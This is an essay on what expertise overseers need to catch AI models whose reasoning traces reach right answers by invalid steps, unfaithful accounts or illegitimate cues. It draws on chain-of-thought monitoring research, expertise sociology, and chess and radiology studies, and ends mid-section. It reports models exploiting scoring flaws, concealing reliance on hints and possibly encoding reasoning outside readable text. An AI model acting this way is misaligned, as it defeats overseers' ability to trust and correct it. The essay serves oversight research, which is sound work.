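# What kind of expertise an overseer needs to catch a model reasoning for the wrong reasons

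## Right answers reached for wrong reasons, and what it takes to notice

AI oversight means judging whether an AI model's output and the way the model reached it are acceptable. An overseer is a person responsible for that judgement. Much of the job is checking answers, which is enough for many purposes. But a model can reach an acceptable answer through an unsound argument, a cue it should have ignored, or a process that its written reasoning leaves out, and checking the answer alone catches none of these. Someone has to judge the reasoning, and it is far from obvious what that person needs to know.

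A pupil simplifying 16/64 sees a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, crosses out both and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is nonsense. The 6 in 16 stands for six units, while the 6 in 64 stands for six tens. Cancelling means dividing the top and bottom by a common factor, which here would be 16.

A suspicious teacher might ask to see the trick used on another fraction. Crossing out the nines in 19/95 gives 1/5, which is also right, and cancelling the shared digit works for 26/65 and 49/98 too. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists these three and 16/64 as the only proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which such cancelling works. The trick fails on 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

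A little algebra shows why. Write the top number with digits a and b and the bottom with digits b and c, so that the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c). Crossing out b gives the right value only if (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). This is the base-ten case of the equation that Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*. Both sides equal 64 for 16/64, but they are 48 and 24 for 12/24. Of the 360 proper fractions with this digit pattern and no zeros, four satisfy the equation. The trick therefore fails for about 99% of them, but it works for 19/95, so a teacher who happened to test it on that fraction would be reassured.

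To object to cancelling the sixes in 16/64, a checker needs to understand place value, know what cancelling is, or at least think to try the same method on 12/24. Knowing that the answer is 1/4 doesn't help. A checker may also have the right knowledge and not use it. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the lecturer Haim Shapira, who once cancelled the sixes in front of an engineering class. No student commented for more than a minute and a half. (In the version on Ekhad's web page, one student protests after a minute.) The anecdote is third-hand, and the students may have stayed silent out of politeness. Still, engineering students know place value, so if the story is roughly true, they lacked a reason to check the method, perhaps because the answer was correct.

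### Reasoning traces and why people read them

AI models now write out a lot of working of this kind. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before or alongside its answer. Researchers first got models to write traces by asking for them, and found that models solved more problems when they did. Developers then began training models to do this. During training, a reasoning model writes a long trace and then an answer. The training process scores the answer, and the model shifts towards the kinds of trace that tend to precede high scores.

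The standard form of this training doesn't score the trace itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity, because the trace is under much less pressure than the final answer to look helpful and harmless, so an intention to cheat may show up only in the trace. Models that exploited flaws in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in their traces. But if only the answer earns a reward, the trace need not be a correct derivation of it, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*.

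Overseers also have a structural reason to read traces. Nearly all the leading models Korbak and colleagues considered use the Transformer, a network design that can perform only a limited number of sequential steps for each piece of text it produces. To carry out a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on a hard enough task some of its reasoning must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues limit this claim to some of the reasoning. The incriminating part could stay inside the network, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

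Human overseers do only part of this reading. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that one advanced AI agent, the monitor, usually reviews another's actions and reasoning text. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should pick up mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, so whoever reads a trace has to judge both competence and conduct. A person must still decide whether a monitor's alarm is justified.

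The traces may also be getting less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) makes a similar forecast based on two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes. Better base models are better at reasoning without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes.

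### Three faults that can occur apart

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes validity from faithfulness, two properties that people often conflate when they talk about "good reasoning". A trace is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace can be valid whatever process produced it, so the text alone cannot establish whether it is faithful. The paper proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model worked.

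Reasoning can be invalid or unfaithful, and it can also rest on an illegitimate basis, meaning a cue, shortcut or aim that the task does not permit or that has no bearing on the question. The fraction can illustrate each of these three faults without the other two.

- **Invalid trace.** A model writes "cancel the sixes", and cancelling the sixes is what it did. The trace is a faithful record of a bad argument.
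- **Unfaithful trace.** A model writes "divide top and bottom by 16", which is impeccable, but it had recalled 1/4 from its training data and would have answered the same without that line.
- **Illegitimate basis.** A model writes "the worksheet file contains a reliable answer key, and the key gives 1/4". The inference is fair and the report is honest, but the task was to work the fraction out.

Researchers have found each of these faults in models, although the kind of evidence varies widely. Puduppully and colleagues studied invalid traces in an unusually clean setting. They trained small language models, the size of the 2019 system GPT-2, on computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every step. The models trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. The share of correct answers that came with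 an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

Just over half of those invalid traces at 23 operations had no error that a reader could find from the trace alone. The sentences were grammatical and the arithmetic was correct. A reader had to compare the trace with the problem to find the error, which was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's illustrations, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that adds manatees where it should add glands still gets the right number because both are 21, as the pupil did with the sixes.

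The same experiments show how little the look of a trace can prove. Some models trained on traces that belonged to entirely different problems. They answered 82% of the problems in the training range correctly without producing one valid trace, but a model that wrote no trace managed 88%, so the borrowed text apparently didn't help. Other models trained on traces whose opening sentences the researchers had scrambled into gibberish. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, these still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, against 25% for the model with no trace. None of their traces passed the program's check, so a trace can help a model without being a valid derivation. The help may well have come from the later sentences, which stayed readable, because with every sentence scrambled the model did worse than with no trace. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they warn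 against extrapolating from such small models to leading ones. However, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found correct-answer errors, meaning right answers with a real mistake on the way, in physics solutions by leading models.

The best-known case of a model using a valid method but describing it unfaithfully is an addition problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers saw inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, an explanation any teacher would accept. The model gave this explanation after answering, whereas a reasoning trace comes before or alongside the answer. The same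 work includes a case closer to a trace. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the answer comes directly from the prompt, bypassing a trace that merely looks plausible. This is hard to catch from outside the network. Even Anthropic's tools for examining a network's internals captured only a fraction of the computation, and using them on a prompt of some tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests how well readers do without such tools by comparing the importance that judges assign to written steps with the steps' actual importance.

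Illegitimate bases are easier to study because a researcher can plant one. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, some were in the question's metadata, and some offered a way to game the grader. The 12 models switched from the correct answer to the hinted one in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of those cases, the model's thinking text and the answer it showed the user differed in faithfulness, with rates from about 20% for one model to 95% for another. Reading only the visible answer is therefore a poor way to learn what influenced the model. An answer key would have caught every case because these hints pointed to wrong answers, but it would have missed the same dependence on hints that were correct.

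A trace may also include some of the bases for an answer and omit others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer looking for right answers reached for wrong reasons needs to know about the helpful hints, which the model rarely acknowledged.

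One hypothesis is that each fault takes a different kind of expertise to catch. An invalid trace would require knowledge of the subject, since only someone who understands fractions can say what is wrong with cancelling the sixes. An unfaithful trace would require knowledge of models, since a mathematics teacher has no professional reason to doubt a correct account of carrying the 1. An illegitimate basis would require knowledge of the task, including what its data contain and what its rules allow, since only someone who knows that the model was not supposed to open the answer key in the worksheet file would see a problem with using it. But the faults can overlap in a single trace, and a good subject specialist might suspect a hidden answer key just because the argument is too short for the difficulty of the question. It may also be that none of the three kinds of knowledge is enough to catch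 an unfaithful trace from its text. Only studies of people and monitors at work can settle how far the division holds.

### Measuring whether an overseer notices

An overseer's hit rate is the share of flawed traces it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything or a false-alarm rate of 0% by flagging nothing. Yeadon and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy as their main measure of detection, which averages the hit rate and the share of sound traces passed. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0.5, as does tossing a coin, on average.

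All these figures measure detection (noticing that something is wrong), not localisation (identifying where). A reader who rejects the pupil's working because it looks too short has detected a fault without locating it, and may have been lucky. Overseers can also be right for the wrong reason, and in a study that records only their verdicts, those cases will count as successes.

A respectable score can still mean a great deal of wasted work when flaws are rare. Take 1,000 traces, of which 10 are flawed, and an overseer or monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 8 of the 10 flawed traces. It also flags 10% of the 990 sound ones, which is 99. That makes 107 flags, of which 8 are true, or about 7.5%. In symbols, with p for the share of traces that are flawed, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are true is

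pH / (pH + (1 − p)F) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 0.075.

Balanced accuracy here is 0.85, yet most of the flags are false. A specialist who needs half an hour per flag would spend more than 53 hours on the 107 flags, with only 4 of those hours going to real flaws, and two flawed traces would still go unflagged. If 500 of the 1,000 traces were flawed and the two rates stayed the same, almost nine flags in ten would be correct. An experiment in which half the traces are flawed can therefore make a reader look far more useful than they would be in ordinary work.

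The two rates also don't matter equally. Raising the hit rate to 100% while leaving false alarms at 10% gives 109 flags, of which 10 (about 9%) are true. Cutting false alarms to 1% while leaving the hit rate at 80% gives about 18 flags, of which 8 (about 45%) are true. The first change gives a higher balanced accuracy (0.95 against roughly 0.90), but an overseer short of time would prefer the second, unless missing a single flaw could be disastrous.

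How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again, because then no person needs to look. Where each flag goes to a scarce specialist, false alarms take up the specialist's time. Localisation then becomes much more valuable, because a flag that names the right step lets the specialist check one line instead of the whole trace.

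## Theories of expertise: doing a subject, talking it, and judging those who do

Sociologists of science face a version of this problem because they study people whose work they cannot do. In 1972 Harry Collins, a British sociologist, began visiting the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. By the late 1990s he could argue with them about the physics of their detectors, though he still couldn't do their calculations or help build the apparatus.

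Collins and his colleague Robert Evans built a classification of expertise around that gap. Its first version, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), has three levels: no expertise, interactional expertise and contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language, gained by long conversation with practitioners, without the ability to do the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work, gained by doing it among practitioners. The levels don't depend on formal qualifications. The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, had no scientific training when fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

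Collins and Evans (2007), in *Rethinking Expertise*, added lower rungs to this ladder. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the book, describes them. The lowest is "beer-mat" knowledge, enough for a pub quiz. The next is the popular understanding people get from journalism and popular books, followed by primary-source knowledge, which comes from reading a field's research papers. A person can reach all three by reading alone, but the two rungs above them require spending time with practitioners.

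### One argument seen from each rung

Levels of expertise matter for oversight only if people at different levels notice different things. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of a dispute from 2000 that gives a way to compare them. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, whose gravitational-wave detectors have arms 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought noise down to the level LIGO needed. Because the same disturbance matters less over a longer arm, he argued, LIGO's arms, which were a hundred times longer, would provide the remaining sensitivity.

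Someone with beer-mat knowledge, who can say that gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, knows too little to test this argument. A reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), compare such knowledge to knowing the rule for the bishop, which doesn't make anyone a chess player. Someone with popular understanding can follow Barish's argument and would probably accept it. Collins interrupted his transcript here to warn readers that his clear account of the physics might make them feel they knew as much as he did, and challenged them to work out what he said next.

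A reader of the research papers might find a problem by looking up how the prototype had been run, but may not know which papers the field takes seriously. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public health services from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. Martin Weinel, whose study is summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*, classes Mbeki's expertise as primary-source knowledge. It led Mbeki to present the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to the debate, with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

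Collins asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the light inside a detector. It hadn't, but LIGO would have to, because longer arms need more light. Collins then asked whether there could be noise that appeared only in that configuration. "Of course," said Barish. The argument had treated length as the only difference between the two machines, and Collins had found another. He could do this without any calculation because he had heard from LIGO's previous director that unexpected noise turned up whenever the configuration changed.

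Barish answered that any such noise would be "technical", meaning tedious to remove but not a fundamental obstacle. Experience reducing noise in a working instrument helps in judging that. Collins accepted that the decision belonged to Barish, and LIGO's upgraded detectors detected a gravitational wave in 2015. Collins's objection had identified a real gap, but it did not prevent detection. An interactional expert may be able to find a missing step and still need a practitioner to judge how much it matters.

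### What practitioners know and don't write down

Much of what separates higher levels of expertise from lower ones is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot. Collins's earliest example is a type of gas laser. Scientists who built early versions from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. This made the wire from it to the top electrode too long, and the laser didn't work. Groups with a working laser had hung the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. People who spent time with those groups copied the arrangement, even if they didn't understand why it mattered.

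The diagram contained no mistakes, so someone checking it line by line would have passed it. Even practical experience did not guarantee success in building a laser. Cardiff University's list includes a 1975 paper about Bob Harrison, who had enormous difficulty building a second laser although his first was working on the other side of the laboratory.

Collins later sorted such cases into types. In one of them, two scientists attend to different variables, so one doesn't think to mention something and the other doesn't think to ask. A reasoning trace can likewise fail because of an unstated condition, even if every written step is correct. How much this matters depends on the subject. An overseer can learn all the rules for cancelling fractions from a book, but may need to have worked in a laboratory to check a trace that proposes a laboratory procedure.

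### Can specialists tell talk from work?

Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise with imitation games, based on the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A judge from a particular group puts written questions to another member and a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Judges could not distinguish colour-blind people who pretended to see colours from people who did see them. The colour-blind people had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note by ear, could not pass as having it, because they had rarely mixed with people who do. In a similar pair of games, blind people passed as sighted much better than sighted people passed as blind. A reviewer of the book in American Scientist (2008) found it odd to treat normal colour vision as a form of expertise. The results do support the narrower claim that people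 can learn to talk convincingly about an ability they lack if they spend enough time among those who have it.

In the best-known game, Collins himself was the pretender. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine more physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Accounts of the result differ. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, a blog post prompted by an article in Slate, says that seven of the nine picked Collins as the real expert. Collins later wrote, in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), that seven could not tell and two picked him. On his account, nobody identified him correctly, and the seven undecided judges are the stronger evidence, because two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter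 of the time.

The rules helped him. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the game excluded mathematical questions, and a single calculation would presumably have given him away. They also acknowledge that it excluded personal questions, such as who supervised the player's doctorate, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

By 2015 Collins suspected that his expertise had faded, and he ran a more elaborate game. Nine people each answered eight questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists familiar with his work. Markers scored the 72 shuffled answers from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern to mark the answers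 too. The table gives the average scores.

| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Neighbouring physicists | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| One outside physicist | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
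| Another outside physicist | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

The specialists gave Collins marks close to those of their own colleagues and well above those of other physicists who worked nearby. The social scientists unconnected to the subject gave everyone similar marks. Collins argues that recognising a right answer takes nearly as much understanding as producing one. The marks he gave fit that claim, since they separate the specialists sharply from the others.

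They also show how such knowledge goes out of date. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was that moving air changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he believed the physicists had got it wrong. He would have been right ten years earlier, but the field had since decided that the air mattered little and that ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Like an overseer raising a false alarm, he had judged sound answers to be wrong.

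These games show that specialists reading competent prose about their own subject may be unable to tell whether its author can do the work in that field. But the games are small, and they tested whether readers could recognise a person who knows the field, not whether they could spot a bad step. Nobody planted errors for the markers to find. Most of Collins's answers were good, so the games also don't show that fluent people talk nonsense.

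Fluency should therefore change an overseer's verdict very little. If 90% of a model's traces are sound, and 98% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones read fluently, then 972 of every 1,000 traces are fluent, and 882 of those are sound. Learning that a trace is fluent would raise the chance that it is sound from 90% to just under 91%. Clumsiness would be a better clue, since 10 of the 28 clumsy traces are flawed, but an overseer who relied on it would miss the other 90 flawed traces.

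### A referee from the field next door

Expertise in one subject can also help in judging work in another. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, by analogy with referred pain, which is felt away from the injury. Their example is the head of a large scientific project, who has done research in a related field and so knows what research involves. They warn against applying the idea too broadly, because scientists' views about distant fields usually rest on tidied-up accounts of how science works.

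The Physics World reviewer thinks they undervalue it. To referee a technical paper on gravitational waves, the reviewer would choose a physicist from another field over a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. The physicist would bring mathematics and experience of handling data and instruments, while the sociologist would have only a qualitative sense of what the specialists care about. When the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about the ban on mathematical questions, the physicist said that mathematics was central to the work.

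Collins's 2015 game offers a little evidence on this dispute. One of the two outside physicists marked almost at random. The other separated the gravitational-wave physicists from everyone else, including Collins, more clearly than any other marker did. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether style had given him away. Two markers are too few to settle much, and the questions suited Collins because they avoided calculation. For a trace full of algebra, the reviewer's choice is surely better. But if the weakness is an assumption that the field dropped years ago, an outsider may have no way of knowing.

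In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later split referred expertise into using technical knowledge from one field in another, which requires at least interactional expertise in the new field, and judging the people in that field, which does not. For example, a manager who has dealt with scientists before knows that those who champion an approach tend to make it sound simple and insist that rival approaches will fail.

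All of this assumes that everyone agrees which field a problem belongs to. American Scientist's reviewer objects that people often disagree about exactly that. In thousands of lawsuits over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, judges had to decide what weight to give epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and pooled analyses of earlier studies. Ranking people within each specialty could not help them decide which specialty to trust. Collins and his colleagues propose that practitioners choose the relevant fields together with social scientists who study expertise. But that requires a panel of experts, which an overseer deciding who should check a model's reasoning trace on drug safety may not have.

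Other critics want a looser definition of interactional expertise. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued in 2014 that it should cover anyone able to interact "interestingly and productively" with contributory experts, partly so that scientists would take more notice of affected communities. Collins and Evans reply with the example of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents were deeply engaged with the question but had not spent time among the researchers and could not tell a credible paper from a discredited one.

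The two sides are partly answering different questions. A person who asks a good question can help a specialist find an error, so the looser definition has some appeal for deciding who may raise a concern. But the MMR case shows that confident people with little knowledge can raise false alarms, which specialists must then take time to answer. Philosophers have also criticized the definition. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that it treats activists, journalists and sociologists alike, and Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds it inconsistent and needlessly vague.

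### Why physicists ignored a well-written paper

Specialists also judge one another, and they can reject an argument without examining its steps. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it "professionally done", with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained, but none of the respondents chose to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had little record of scientific achievement, and the journal and the paper mostly cited the same small circle. To them it looked like a typical crank's attack on relativity.

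These physicists did not find the paper's error, and most of their reasons for dismissing it had nothing to do with its content. One admitted the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". People with too much to read need such shortcuts, but an overseer who is used to judging papers by where they come from can apply few of them to a reasoning trace. A trace has no journal or friendly citations, and the model that wrote it may have written thousands of others in the same polished style.

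Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack scientists' judgement about whom to take seriously, except where people have already written that judgement down. Scientists learn it through years of conversation in small, closed groups, but models learn mainly from writing, where a fringe paper can look like any other. Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to grow cleverer only because the human writing they draw on improves, and that they fail on questions nobody has discussed.

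To test this, Collins and Thorne altered a famous puzzle in April 2025. In the original, a contestant who wants to win a car picks one of three boxes, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer the goat. All 20 models advised switching without considering that possibility, but all ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered it.

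The comparison is less fair than it looks. The researchers had just explained the ordinary puzzle to the human group, which must have drawn attention to the new detail, and they discarded four of the 14 replies. Two of the remaining ten advised sticking with the first box because the odds were now 50:50. Sticking is right for someone who wants a goat, but it gives a 2/3 chance of getting one, so these two people reached the right answer for the wrong reason. ChatGPT had also handled perfectly an earlier variation by Collins, in which the goats fouled the floor on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne call that success a puzzle.

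Two results in mathematics have since made the wider claim out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, The Decoder, May 2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. People had written a great deal about both problems, but that writing did not contain answers the models could copy.

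Collins and Thorne allow one exception, for "hypernormal" sciences, in which researchers agree so completely on procedure that progress means working through set puzzles. Mathematicians do agree unusually well on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that hypernormal work needs time and resources, not creativity, which hardly fits problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If every field where a model makes a discovery is reclassified as hypernormal afterward, no discovery could disprove their claim.

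These results didn't test the narrower point about judgement, so it still stands. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Anyone who knows the algebra can check it without having an opinion about who found it. Long proofs are much harder to referee, but their correctness also depends on their steps. In a field without such a check, deciding which claims deserve attention may still depend on what specialists tell one another.

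### Choosing between experts from outside

People outside a field still have to decide whom to believe. Collins and Evans point out that outsiders can ask whether a claim contradicts itself, whether it suits its author's interests and whether the author has been unreliable before. Collins and colleagues add that outsiders can also use local knowledge. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria, for example, distrusted official reassurances because they knew the plant had been less than open in the past. A little general science also allows a person to dismiss someone who knows even less, such as a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them.

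The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts disagree and cannot assess their technical claims directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that remain:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified judges say about the experts, including their credentials
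- signs of interest or bias
- track records

Goldman is wary of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, since a practised debater can reply that way without being right. Agreement among experts is not always good evidence either. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. An overseer who asks three similar AI monitors about the same trace should worry about this, because the monitors may share a blind spot.

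Track records are the most promising evidence on the list, because a novice can sometimes check them. Few people can follow the astronomy behind an eclipse forecast, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. But such a record shows an overseer only how often the answers were right. The pupil who cancels digits would have a perfect record on the four fractions where the trick works. A track record helps to expose bad reasoning only if it includes cases where the bad method and the good one give different answers.

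### Learning what to see

Charles Goodwin, an anthropologist, argued in *Professional Vision* (1994) that members of a profession learn shared ways of seeing. He watched archaeologists teach students to find patterns in dirt by comparing damp soil with a chart of standard colours, scratching lines around features with a trowel and drawing the results on maps. A trained archaeologist can see where a post once stood in what looks to a newcomer like brown earth with a stain in it. The skill is partly tacit, but it also relies on categories and tools that the whole profession uses, so one archaeologist can correct another.

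Goodwin's other case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The prosecution treated the video as self-explanatory. The defence called a police expert, who divided the beating into separate uses of force and interpreted small movements of King's body as signs of resistance. The jury convicted none of the officers. The expert's categories came from real police training and helped jurors see a man on the ground as a threat.

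Training of this kind could help an overseer notice a suspicious step that an untrained reader would miss. But whether the overseer should trust that hunch depends partly on how regular the patterns are and how soon people learn of their mistakes. Shared training also makes a second opinion less informative, because two specialists who learned the same categories may agree about a trace either because both are right or because neither learned to look for what is wrong with it.

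## Laboratory experiments on how experts notice errors

Psychologists study how expertise affects error detection by showing specialists and beginners the same material and recording what each group notices. Unlike someone observing professionals at work, the experimenters usually know the right answer, often because they planted the flaw themselves. However, the material is artificial, such as a short proof or an isolated chess position, and samples tend to be small because specialists are scarce and busy.

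### Recognising a familiar pattern

In early research on chess, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but that weaker players spend much of their time on bad ones. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what players see to explain this difference. They showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the board from memory. In middle-game positions, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

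Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees familiar groups of pieces and remembers each group as a single item, rather than simply having a better memory. They tested only three players, but de Groot had found the same pattern in others, and a further set of nine positions produced the same ranking (81%, 49% and 33% of pieces correct). The result for random boards has needed some correction, because a later review of such experiments found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even there.

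The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable", although nobody had asked these players to find a mistake. That reaction is close to what one would want from an overseer. Someone who knows what good play looks like will notice a departure from it. This ability helps less when a wrong step takes the usual form, as when an incorrect line of algebra looks like many correct ones.

Some experiments give radiologists almost no time to look for faults. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes a classic experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed X-rays for a fifth of a second, and experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. Evans and colleagues, among others, later found that radiologists who saw mammograms for a quarter or half a second detected abnormalities at better than chance. The scores in these experiments correspond to a d′ of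 about 1, where d′ measures how well a person separates two kinds of item and guessing gives 0. With a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer, a reader flags about 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

*Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* sets out an influential theory that radiologists sense a possible abnormality from the image as a whole before they locate it. Evans and colleagues went further and concluded that radiologists given only a glimpse could tell that something was wrong but not where. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* points out that a reader who sees an image for half a second has no time to search it and must rely on this overall impression.

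The stronger conclusion has not held up well. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists saw mammograms for either 250 or 1,000 milliseconds and located the abnormalities better than chance at both durations. In some trials they seemed to detect an abnormality without locating it, but in most of these they may have guessed correctly that one was there or marked a point slightly too far from it. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* approached the question indirectly. A nodule in a chest image shown for 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention to its location even when it was irrelevant to their task, but this did not happen with untrained people. When asked to look for nodules, the radiologists found 64% of them and the untrained group found 49%.

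A hunch that something is wrong may therefore include a rough idea of where. On its own, the hunch is weak evidence. If one image in 100 is abnormal, a reader who flags 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones will be right about only one flag in 45. The hunch is useful mainly as a reason for the radiologist to keep looking. These results apply even less directly to overseers, because nobody can take in a page of reasoning in a quarter of a second. A mathematician may well feel that a proof is too short before finding the gap, but these experiments don't show how often such a feeling is right.

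Studies of fingerprint examiners suggest how long it takes to become expert at comparing prints. Tangen and colleagues tested examiners and novices on pairs of prints, some from the same finger and others that were only similar. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* describes a follow-up that used prints from real cases and added two groups of trainees. In both experiments, the examiners' advantage came from recognising very similar prints as different. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of 17.5 years. New trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were less willing than novices to declare a match but no better at telling matching prints from similar ones.

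That last result suggests a risk in giving overseers a short course. People who have just learned that models make subtle mistakes might reject more traces, both sound and flawed, without getting better at telling them apart. A manager who counted only the flawed traces these overseers rejected would wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

Fingerprint examiners' skill survives a good deal of interference. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) turned prints upside down, added visual noise and showed the two prints of a pair five seconds apart, and examiners could still tell matches from non-matches. But the skill is narrow. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, examiners beat novices at comparing fingerprints they saw for only 400 milliseconds, but did no better than novices with upside-down faces. An overseer's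 skill at reading one model's traces may likewise carry over to another model's if the traces are similar in kind, but may not if they are too different.

### Reading a proof for its gaps

Proofs are much closer to reasoning traces than X-rays are. At Loughborough University in England, researchers recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. Three of the proofs used clearly flawed reasoning to argue for true theorems.

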